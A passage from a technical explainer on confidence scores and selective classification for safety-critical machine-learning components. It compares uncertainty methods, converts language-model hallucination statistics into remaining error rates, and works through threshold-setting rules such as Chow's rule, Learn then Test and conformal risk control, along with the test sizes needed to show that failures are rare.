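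On the tissue samples, the best score's average RER was less than half that of softmax. On the other five datasets, the improvement was between 2% and 17%. Some of the gain may come from higher accuracy, because methods such as DeepGamblers change the classifier as well as the score.

Learned confidence ranked in the upper half of the 13 scores on CIFAR-10, where it had been a strong second in 2020, but it came last on three of the other datasets. Traub and colleagues did not test deep ensembles or evidential learning.

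### Does the 2020 ranking still hold?

More recent networks do not show the weakness of softmax that Henne and colleagues saw in VGG16. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 20 scores on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, under 77 test conditions. These included blur, noise, drawings of the objects and photographs unusually hard to classify. The best score was their own, CANARY, which combines softmax with a measure, based on the network's internal features, of how typical the image is of the predicted class. The table shows the average number of certain errors per 1,000 inputs, as before.

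| Network | Softmax | CANARY |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 155.3 | 153.3 |

The best of 20 scores improved on softmax by about 1% or less on ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16, and by just over 1% on EfficientNet-B4. The differences between the networks were much larger. CANARY's advantage is its consistency. It was at least as good as softmax on a version of the AURC in 382 of 385 combinations of network and test condition. CANARY cannot detect an error when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

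Many of the other scores were clearly worse than softmax, especially some designed to detect unfamiliar images. One of these, based on the distance to the nearest training images, had 173.6 certain errors per 1,000 on ViT-B/16. Detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from detecting errors, because how unusual an image is doesn't determine how hard it is to classify.

Shin and Kim compared only scores that developers can add to a finished network, which leaves out ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero included both in *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications* (2026). Their networks outline tumours in brain, lung, pancreas and abdominal scans, and doctors review the low-confidence outlines. An outline counts as good if its Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline from 0 to 1, is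 at least 0.7. If good outlines are treated as correct predictions, the paper's "risk" is the RER and its "automation gain" is the RAR.

On the abdominal scans, an ensemble of 10 networks came first on the usual general measures, including the AURC. But when Rimez and colleagues fixed a maximum RER and compared the RARs, the ranking of methods depended on the limit and on the cut-off for a good outline. With a limit of 3%, the models reached an RAR above 50% on brain scans. Most of the pancreas models had an RAR below 3%, so the system might accept more bad outlines than good ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 brought the RAR for brain scans down to 40% or less. (All these RARs are cautious estimates that allow for the small test sets.)

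Their paper also shows how easily people confuse the RER with selective risk. One example has an RER limit of 5% and an RAR of 27%. The limit applies to all outlines, including those that go to a doctor, so up to 5 in 32 of the outlines that the system accepts, or about 16%, could be bad. The paper instead states that fewer than 5% of the automated outlines will be bad.

The 2020 ranking holds only in part. It put deep ensembles first, and no later study covered here overturns that, but the larger comparisons left them out, and in the tumour study their lead depended on the requirements. Monte Carlo dropout still usually beats softmax by a small margin. Learned confidence has not kept its second place, and softmax is a stronger baseline than the VGG16 results suggested. A developer with limited time would probably gain more from a more accurate network than from a more elaborate uncertainty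 score.

### Unfamiliar inputs

All these methods do much worse when the test images differ from the training images. In the benchmark by Traub and colleagues, the average RER of softmax on CIFAR-10 was 0.49% for ordinary test images and 6.8% for images with added noise, blur and similar damage. With Monte Carlo dropout, the RER for the damaged images was still 6.0%.

Images from unknown classes are even harder to handle. A network trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes has no correct answer for a picture of a house number, so every such prediction is an error unless its score is low enough for the system to reject it. When the test included house numbers, softmax had an average RER of 29.1%, and the best of the 13 scores had 28.7%.

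Much of the increase in AUGRC on corrupted images comes from lower accuracy. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports accuracy and AUGRC for image classifiers on clean images, corrupted images and images that an attacker has altered to cause errors. The last column of the table gives the lowest AUGRC that any score could reach at that accuracy, ½(1 − accuracy)², so that the effect of accuracy can be separated from the effect of the score.

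| One of the classifiers | Accuracy | Average RER (AUGRC) | Average RER with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.1% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Corrupted images | 76.1% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Attacked images | 51.6% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

Under attack, even a perfect confidence score would have lowered the average RER by less than one percentage point. The system makes so many errors that at high coverage it must accept some of them, however it ranks its predictions. On the corrupted images, by contrast, a perfect score would have halved the average RER.

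In other cases, the scores fail along with the predictions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, on satellite and aerial images. The researchers trained only a final layer on top of each encoder, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

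Mean accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest, while the models stayed overconfident. Rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions raised the accuracy of the rest on clean images, but this benefit shrank to about zero as the cloud level increased. At 15% accuracy with no benefit from rejection, a system that accepts 90% of the images has an RER of about 77%. Cloud covers the whole image at the highest level, so no classifier could be expected to do well, but a useful confidence score would have been low.

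Lehmann and colleagues also counted confident errors, meaning wrong predictions with a score above 0.9, on images whose internal representation in the encoder changed unusually much when the images were damaged. These errors made up 9.9% of the test images on average. The RER at a threshold of 0.9 must be at least that high, because the count excludes confident errors on images whose representation changed less. The share was 14% for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those trained on everyday photographs. The two groups also differ in design and size, so the training images may not be the cause of the difference.

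The usual remedies helped little. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, barely changed the gap between confidence and accuracy under moderate cloud. Ensembles narrowed the gap somewhat at that level but widened it for one encoder under the heaviest cloud. These ensembles consisted of five final layers on the same encoder, so their members' predictions could differ much less than those of the separate networks in the 2020 study. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the gap under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

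### Models that put their confidence into words

Some models can state their confidence as part of the answer. Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, tested this with six models that take images and text and have 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions about brain scans, such as whether a tumour was visible and on which side, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

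In the study, the share of answers that were wrong and had a stated confidence of at least 80 ranged from 33% to 46%. Since the models answered practically every question, this share is the RER at a threshold of 0.8.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong with confidence of at least 80 (RER) | Errors that the threshold removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 33.0% | 33.0% | almost none |
| MedGemma-4B | 42.9% | 42.8% | almost none |
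| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.7% | 36.0% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.6% | 35.7% | 27% |

Gemma-4-12B had the lowest RER only because it was the most accurate. Its average confidence on wrong answers was 97, so rejecting answers with confidence below 80 could hardly reduce its errors. MedGemma-4B, which is based on an earlier Gemma model and has additional medical training, was better than that earlier model at detecting tumours but no less confident when wrong. The researchers also showed the models 70 images that were not brain scans, including photographs and random noise. The models refused appropriately in 37% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. These results apply to stated confidence, and the models' internal probabilities might rank answers better.

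### Language models that may decline to answer

A language model can also reject a question by saying that it does not know. This requires no threshold, so each model has a single pair of RER and RAR values instead of a curve. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that allows such answers. The firm Artificial Analysis runs the test and publishes each model's accuracy and "hallucination rate". Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, so it is the RAR. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

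The hallucination rate is therefore neither the RER nor selective risk. To get the RER, we multiply it by the share of questions without a correct answer:

$$\text{RER} = h\,(1-a)$$

Here *h* is the hallucination rate and *a* is the accuracy. For example, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% when the test came out in November 2025. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the 61% of questions it didn't get right, which is 49% of all questions.

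Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In autumn 2026, it listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 67% accuracy with a net score of 43. The model's remaining error rate (RER) was therefore 67 − 43 = 24%, and its hallucination rate was 24/33, or 73%.

| Model | Accuracy (RAR) | Hallucination rate | RER | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
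| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions, but Fable gave four times as many correct ones. An answer from Haiku is therefore less trustworthy than one from Fable, and no more trustworthy than one from GPT-5. Fable's hallucination rate is still almost three times Haiku's, because that rate only measures how a model behaves when it lacks the correct answer. As a model learns more, those questions become fewer and probably harder, so its hallucination rate can stay high while its remaining error rate falls.

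For some newer models, the published figures give only an upper limit on the RER. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 with an accuracy of 79%, so its RER is at most 21%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had hallucination rates of 4% at certain settings, so their RER at those settings was below 4%, whatever their accuracy.

Like the RER, the hallucination rate is zero for a model that declines every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the autumn list, at 1%.

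## How should the confidence threshold be set?

Bloomfield and colleagues advise engineers to write requirements that limit the two rates but don't specify the threshold. A maximum remaining error rate (RER) and a minimum remaining accuracy rate (RAR) define a tolerable region in the top left corner of the RAR-against-RER plot. If part of a component's curve lies in this region, any threshold corresponding to a point on that part meets the requirement. Otherwise, no threshold does, and the developers need a more accurate classifier or a better confidence score.

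The same threshold can be stricter for one component than for another. In the Henne study, learned confidence mostly gave lower scores than the deep ensemble but separated right from wrong predictions about as well, so a threshold of 0.7 for learned confidence is comparable to 0.9 for the deep ensemble. Retraining can also shift the scores, so developers have to reset the threshold each time. Some of Henne's methods reached an RAR above 80% with an RER below 0.1% on the traffic signs. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that requirements of this form may be feasible, although a real system would need much better results.

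### Chow's rule

When several thresholds meet the requirement, one can choose between them by weighing the harm of errors against the harm of refusals. *SafePredict* (Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, 2017) recounts C. K. Chow's result that the best trade-off between errors and refusals comes from rejecting any prediction whose probability of being right is below a certain level.

The level follows from two costs. Let *p* be the probability that a prediction is right, *E* the cost of an undetected error and *F* the cost of a fallback. Accepting the prediction costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average, and rejecting it costs *F*. Accepting is therefore at least as good if

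$$(1-p)\,E \le F, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p \ge 1 - \frac{F}{E}$$

If an undetected error is 100 times as bad as a fallback, the threshold is 0.99. Accepting a prediction with a 98% chance of being right would be as bad as two fallbacks on average, while accepting one with a 99.5% chance would be only half as bad as a fallback. If an undetected error is 10 times as bad as a fallback, the threshold is 0.9.

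Chow assumed known probabilities, but nobody knows *p* for a camera image, and the confidence score is only a stand-in. Developers can apply the same costs to counts instead. The average cost per input is

$$E \cdot \text{RER} + F \cdot (1 - \text{RER} - \text{RAR})$$

Lowering the threshold reduces this cost as long as each additional error comes with more than *E*/*F* − 1 additional correct predictions, which is 99 at a ratio of 100 to 1. In the earlier 10,000-input example, lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 adds 100 correct predictions per additional error, so 0.9 has a very slightly lower cost. Applying Chow's rule directly to the scores would have given 0.99. The thresholds differ because predictions with scores between 0.9 and 0.99 were wrong less than 1% of the time, so their scores were too low.

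Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that meaningful costs are often hard to state, such as the cost of disengaging an autopilot. They prefer to fix a target error rate instead. But a target still implies a cost ratio. In the example, developers who insist on 0.99 accept 1,515 more fallbacks to avoid 15 errors, which makes sense only if an error is more than 101 times as bad as a fallback. Developers can calculate this ratio to check whether a requirement is reasonable.

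### When the fallback is dangerous

Some fallbacks are hazardous. For example, a car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may be hit from behind. Bloomfield and colleagues, however, assume a safe fallback, and so do Weiss and Tonella (2022) in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*.

Suppose an undetected error leads to a crash in 1 of 1,000 cases. On a quiet street, braking leads to a crash in 1 of a million cases, so an undetected error is 1,000 times as dangerous as braking and Chow's threshold is 0.999. On a busy motorway, braking leads to a crash in 1 of 20,000 cases, so an undetected error is only 20 times as dangerous and the threshold is 0.95. If braking were as dangerous as an undetected error, a low score should never make the car brake.

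With these figures, the example component has the following expected number of crashes per 10,000 inputs:

| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| RER | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| Crashes on the quiet street | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Crashes on the motorway | 0.069 | 0.130 |

On the motorway, the stricter threshold lowers the RER but nearly doubles the number of crashes. A requirement for such a system should therefore also limit how often the fallback occurs in each kind of traffic. A gentler fallback, such as easing off the accelerator, would lower *F* and allow a stricter threshold.

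### Calibration and ranking quality

Chow's rule works on confidence scores only if they are well calibrated, so that, for example, 99% of the predictions with a score of 0.99 are right. If only 95% of those predictions are right and an error is 100 times as bad as a fallback, accepting one is on average five times as bad as falling back, so the system should have rejected them. Setting the threshold by limits on the RER and RAR requires only that the scores rank the predictions well.

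Rescaling the scores without changing their order, for example by squaring them, moves the threshold but leaves the RAR-against-RER curve unchanged. Such a rescaling can make the scores well calibrated, but it cannot improve the trade-off between errors and correct predictions.

Some calibration methods make the trade-off worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in a range with a single value, which creates ties. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* advises against using it for selective classification.

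Temperature scaling is a less obvious case. Let *T* be the constant that divides the raw outputs, and let *g*ⱼ be the gap between the largest raw output and the output for another class *j*. The softmax score of the prediction is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-g_j/T}}$$

With two classes, the sum has a single term. The score then rises with the gap at every temperature, so changing *T* never changes the order of the predictions. With three or more classes, it can:

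| | Gaps to the other two classes | Score at *T* = 1 | Score at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 4 and 12 | 0.982 | 0.879 |
| Image B | 5 and 5 | 0.987 | 0.859 |

At a very low temperature, the order depends only on the smallest gap, so B ranks above A, with 5 against 4. At a very high temperature, the order depends on the sum of the gaps, so A ranks above B, with 16 against 10.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* tested three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling made the confidence scores much better calibrated but left the distance to a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced that distance the most, because averaging several networks can substantially reorder the predictions.

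Developers who choose one threshold from counts can therefore skip calibration. They need calibration if the system applies Chow's rule at runtime with costs that vary by situation.

### Why the test set should not choose the threshold

Suppose the limit on the RER is 0.1%, and the developers set the threshold on a test set of 10,000 inputs. They lower it until they have accepted 10 errors and stop just above the score of the 11th, which would break the limit. The measured RER is 0.10%, but the true RER is about 0.11% on average.

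To see why, add one new input from the same source. It is a certain error if it is wrong and scores higher than the 11th error in the test set, which puts it among the 11 highest-scoring errors of all 10,001 inputs. Each input is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability is 11 in 10,001. If the developers had allowed no errors, the measured RER would be zero and the true RER would average 1 in 10,001.

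The bias is much larger if the developers also use the test set to choose between networks. Suppose 20 networks each have a true RER of 0.1%, and their errors are independent. Each would make about 10 certain errors on 10,000 inputs, but the best of the 20 would make fewer than 5 on average, so its measured RER would be less than half the true value.

Geifman and El-Yaniv chose thresholds for CIFAR-10 on half of the test images and checked them on the other half. For a target of 1%, selective risk was 0.79% on the first half and 0.92% on the second. It was higher on the second half for five of the six targets. This is weak evidence of bias because the difference was largest at 98% coverage, where the threshold hardly matters. The second half probably contained harder images.

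The remedy is to use three separate datasets. The developers train the network on the first, choose the threshold on the second (the tuning set) and measure both rates on the third without changing the network or the threshold. If a bad result leads them to adjust the threshold, the third set has become tuning data, and they need a new one for measurement. The methods below reduce the risk of a bad result by allowing for chance in the choice of threshold. Papers on these methods usually call the tuning set the "calibration set", although the name doesn't refer to calibrated scores.

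### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), looks for the lowest threshold that keeps selective risk below a target. It works as follows:

1. Sort the tuning inputs by confidence score and place the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted predictions and the errors among them.
3. Use these counts to compute an upper confidence bound on selective risk.
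4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold. Otherwise, raise it. Each move halves the remaining range.
5. Repeat until the range is used up, then report the last threshold and its bound.

Each additional threshold that SGR tries raises the chance that a bad one will look good, so SGR divides the permitted probability of failure, *δ*, by the number of attempts, which is 13 for 5,000 inputs. If the inputs are independent draws from the operating distribution, SGR guarantees that the true selective risk exceeds the reported bound with probability below *δ*. The reported bound may be far from the target if the scores rank predictions very badly.

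The proof has a gap. The thresholds that SGR tries depend on the labels it has already used, so a strict correction would have to cover every threshold the search might have reached.

On CIFAR-10, with a target selective risk of 1% and a *δ* of 0.001, SGR accepted 78.6% of the held-out images, with a selective risk of 0.92%. The RER is selective risk multiplied by coverage, so it was 0.72%. Because coverage can't exceed 1, an upper bound on selective risk is also an upper bound on the RER.

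### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. For a limit on the RER, the procedure is:

1. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient before looking at the tuning data.
2. For each threshold, compute the probability of seeing so few certain errors if the true RER were exactly at the limit.
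3. Start with the strictest threshold and approve thresholds in order as long as this probability is at most *δ*. Stop at the first failure.
4. Use any approved threshold, normally the lowest, because it has the highest RAR.

All approved thresholds meet the limit with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. The procedure does not need to divide *δ* among the thresholds, because it cannot approve any bad threshold unless it approves the first bad one on the list, and the probability of that is at most *δ*. If the thresholds have no natural order, the developers can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides *δ* by the number of thresholds. Like SGR, the method assumes that the inputs are independent and come from the same distribution.

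Learn then Test also works for selective risk. In an experiment on ImageNet, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 of the 5,000 tuning images. A test on so few predictions is unlikely to succeed. At their limit of 15% and a *δ* of 0.1, a threshold needs at least 15 accepted predictions to pass, even if all of them are correct. The RER avoids this problem because its denominator includes all inputs.

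The method can check a maximum RER and a minimum RAR together by approving a threshold only if it passes both tests. The strictest threshold is then a bad place to start, because its RAR is close to zero. Developers can use separate data to find a promising starting point.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a simpler rule with a weaker guarantee. It applies to any loss that can only fall as the threshold becomes stricter. The RER fits if a certain error has a loss of 1 and everything else a loss of 0. With *k* certain errors among *n* tuning inputs, the developers choose the lowest threshold for which

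$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where *α* is the limit on the RER. The added 1 corrects exactly the bias from choosing the threshold on the same data. The inputs only have to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the tuning inputs and the new input is equally likely. This is a weaker condition than independence.

The guarantee applies to the average RER over many possible tuning sets, so the RER for a particular tuning set can exceed the limit. The table compares the rules for a limit of 0.1% and 10,000 tuning inputs, assuming the developers lower the threshold as far as each rule allows.

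| Rule | Certain errors allowed | Average true RER | Probability that the true RER is above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured RER of at most 0.1% | 10 | 0.11% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 0.10% | 46% |
| Learn then Test in a fixed order, *δ* = 5% | 4 | 0.05% | 3% |
| Learn then Test with Bonferroni, 1,001 thresholds, *δ* = 5% | 0 | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Learn then Test is the better choice for a manufacturer that sets one threshold and installs it in every car, because a 46% chance of missing the limit is hard to defend in that case. The average better suits an operator that sets new thresholds often, because high and low error rates then balance out over time.

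### Selective risk and recent methods

Conformal risk control does not work directly for selective risk. Keeping selective risk at or below *α* means keeping an average loss at or below zero, where an accepted error has a loss of 1 − *α*, an accepted correct prediction −*α* and a rejected input 0. A stricter threshold lowers this loss when it rejects an error but raises it when it rejects a correct prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that when a loss can rise in this way, the average loss under their rule can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

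*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a general fix that replaces each loss with the highest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. This is useless for selective risk because the loss for a correct prediction becomes 0 at every threshold. Correct predictions can then no longer offset errors, so the method has to reject everything.

*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule designed for selective risk. The rule accepts as many predictions as possible while keeping *k* + 1 ≤ *αm*, where *m* is the number of accepted tuning predictions and *k* is the number of errors among them. In the paper's experiments with language models, the error rate stayed below the target, and the rule accepted more correct answers than methods based on upper confidence bounds.

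Wang and colleagues state that the rule keeps selective risk at or below *α* for all exchangeable data, but a small example contradicts this. Ten predictions are, from most to least confident, right, right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. One of them, chosen at random, serves as the new input, the other nine are used for tuning, and *α* is 50%. The rule accepts the new prediction in seven of the ten cases, and the prediction is wrong in four of those seven (57%). The risk exceeds *α* because leaving a wrong prediction out of the tuning set lowers the error rate among the rest, which lowers the threshold.

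*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) accounts for this effect by estimating how much the loss changes when one input is left out and tightening the target by that amount. On ImageNet, with 1,000 tuning images and a target of 90% accuracy among accepted predictions, the correction was only 0.006. It raised accuracy from just below 90% to slightly above it. Learn then Test was much more conservative and accepted fewer predictions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) starts from the same loss as Wang and colleagues, but its guarantee holds only for large tuning sets.

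Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, cover both quantities. Their "marginal deployment risk" is the expected RER when each error counts as 1. They recommend it when total harm must stay within a fixed limit, and a form of selective risk when every accepted prediction should be low-risk. Their method also allows losses between 0 and 1, so a missed pedestrian can count for more than a false alarm.

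For each new input, the method uses the tuning data to compute a number *e* ≥ 0 such that the average of *eL* is at most 1, where *L* is the unknown loss. The system accepts the prediction if *e* ≥ 1/*α*. Whenever it accepts, *αe* is at least 1, so the loss it incurs is at most *αeL*, and the average of *αeL* is at most *α*. The guarantee again holds on average and requires exchangeable data, although Bai and Jin extend it to some changes in the operating distribution.

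SafePredict makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. It compares the classifier with an imaginary predictor that always refuses and has a constant loss equal to the target error rate. After each input, SafePredict uses the true answer to shift weight towards whichever of the two had the lower loss. The system uses the classifier's next prediction with a probability equal to the classifier's weight. In the long run, the error rate among accepted predictions stays at or below the target, even if conditions change. However, the system needs the true answer after every input, including those it refused, and this is usually unavailable to a car on the road.

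## How many test inputs are needed to show that failures are rare?

A measured remaining error rate (RER) can be too low by luck. A component with a true RER of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of making no certain errors on 1,000 test inputs, and its measured RER is then zero. A safety argument therefore needs an upper confidence bound, which lies above the true rate with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The calculations below assume that the test inputs are independent draws from the operating distribution and that the developers fixed the threshold beforehand. (The next section covers test sets that differ from actual use.)

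### Tests without failures

Let *p* be the true RER. The component gets through one input without a certain error with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent inputs with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely such a clean result becomes. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which its probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

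The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Solving for *p* gives the rule of three: after *n* inputs without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*. Even a perfect result on MNIST's 10,000 test images cannot show that the RER is below 0.03%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free inputs, 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
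|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 693 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6,930 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 693,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 693 million | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

The table includes the 50% confidence level because carmakers sometimes use it for vehicle components (Kalra and Paddock, *Driving to Safety*, 2016). At this level, a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes the test half the time.

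A 95% confidence level means that if testers ran many such tests, at most 5% of their upper bounds would be below the true failure rate. It does not mean that this particular component has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

### Tests with failures

The same reasoning works when the component makes *k* certain errors. The bound is the value of *p* at which a result of *k* or fewer errors has a probability of only 5%:

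$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

Statisticians call the solution the exact binomial or Clopper-Pearson bound. With *k* = 0, the sum has a single term and the formula reduces to the one above. For small failure rates, the bound is a fixed number divided by *n*:

| Errors in the test | Upper bound (95%) | Bound divided by measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4.7 |
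| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 3.1 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 2.1 |
| 20 | 29.1/*n* | 1.5 |
| 100 | 118/*n* | 1.2 |

In the earlier example, the classifier made 5 certain errors on 10,000 inputs at a threshold of 0.99. Its measured RER is 0.05%, and the upper bound is 0.105%. Published 95% intervals are often two-sided, with 2.5% on each side, which would put the upper end at 0.117%.

A common shortcut treats the error count as normally distributed and adds 1.645 times its square root to get an upper limit. For 5 errors, this gives 0.087%, which is too low, and for no errors it gives zero. Kalra and Paddock use the shortcut only when they expect more than 30 failures.

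### Why a stricter threshold makes the estimate less precise

Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 cut the example's certain errors from 20 to 5. The measured RER fell by a factor of 4, but the upper bound fell only by a factor of 2.8, from 0.29% to 0.105%, because chance variation is larger relative to a smaller count. A count of *k* errors typically varies by about √*k*, which is 22% of the count for 20 errors and 45% for 5. The estimate still became more precise in absolute terms, as the gap between the measured rate and the bound shrank from 0.09 to 0.055 percentage points.

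To estimate a failure rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, testers need about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures, according to Kalra and Paddock. Components that fail less often need more test inputs to produce that many failures, about 48,000 at an RER of 0.2% and 192,000 at 0.05%.

The remaining accuracy rate (RAR) is much easier to measure. In the example, the RAR is 75%, with a lower 95% bound of 74.3%. If a requirement limits both rates, each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 10%.

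### How a good component can fail the test

Suppose the limit on the RER is 0.1%. With 10,000 test inputs, the upper bound stays below the limit only if the component makes at most 4 certain errors. The component in the example made 5, so it fails the test, although its measured RER is half the limit. A component with a true RER of 0.05% makes 5 certain errors on average in such a test and fails it 56% of the time.

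Developers can reduce this risk by testing on more inputs and allowing more errors. Each test in the table has at most about a 5% chance of passing a component whose true RER is 0.1% or higher.

| Certain errors allowed | Test inputs | Chance of passing at a true RER of 0.05% | Chance of passing at a true RER of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | 99.9% |
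| 22 | 31,400 | 95% | almost 100% |

The zero-failure test is the cheapest, but it suits only components that are far better than the limit. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for planning the size of a test for a machine-learning component. If *p*₀ is the limit, *p* is the failure rate that the developers expect and both are small, the formula comes to

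$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_0}}{p_0-p}\right)^2$$

Here *α* is the accepted risk of failing a good component, *β* is the accepted risk of passing a bad one, and *z* is the matching value from the normal distribution, which is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With a limit of 0.1%, an expected rate of 0.05% and both risks at 5%, the formula gives about 31,500 inputs, consistent with the last row of the table.

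Developers whose component fails the test cannot simply repeat it on fresh inputs until the component passes. A component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once.

### From failures per hour to failures per frame

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), convert an hourly safety target into a rate per input. If *P* is the permitted probability of failure over *t* hours and *K* is the number of inputs per hour, then

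$$p = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{Kt} \approx \frac{P}{Kt}$$

The second-strictest level of IEC 61508 allows at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour in continuous operation. If every certain error on a frame were a dangerous failure, a component that processes 10 frames a second (36,000 an hour) could have an RER of at most 10⁻⁷/36,000, or about 3 × 10⁻¹². By the rule of three, testers would need about a trillion frames without a certain error, which is 30 million hours of driving, or 3,400 years for a single car. A lower frame rate would not shorten the drive, because the permitted error rate per frame would rise in proportion.

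Treating every frame error as a hazard is usually too strict. Besides the brief or distant errors described earlier, the component may confuse two classes that call for the same reaction, such as a bus and a lorry. If only 1 in 100,000 certain errors leads to a hazard, the permitted RER rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and about 11 million inputs without a certain error are enough.

However, the figure of 1 in 100,000 needs evidence too. If it comes from testing alone, the rule of three requires 300,000 certain errors without a single hazard. Testers can produce such errors deliberately in a simulator, but they have to resemble the errors the component makes on the road, including those that last for many frames.

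### The 1993 arguments against testing for very high reliability

Long before neural networks were common, Butler and Finelli at NASA considered a flight-control system whose probability of failing during a 10-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this requirement fails once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

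They then examined two methods that might show more than plain testing can. The first, reliability growth modelling, extrapolates from how much a program improves as programmers find and repair its faults. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control requirement after 23 repairs. But later faults cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take an expected 340,000 years.

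The other method is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson had tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than would be expected if failures were independent. Showing by experiment that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system.

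Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, who has seen *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

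After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is 50%. Being 95% sure of the next 1,000 hours would require 19,000 failure-free hours first. A 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure.

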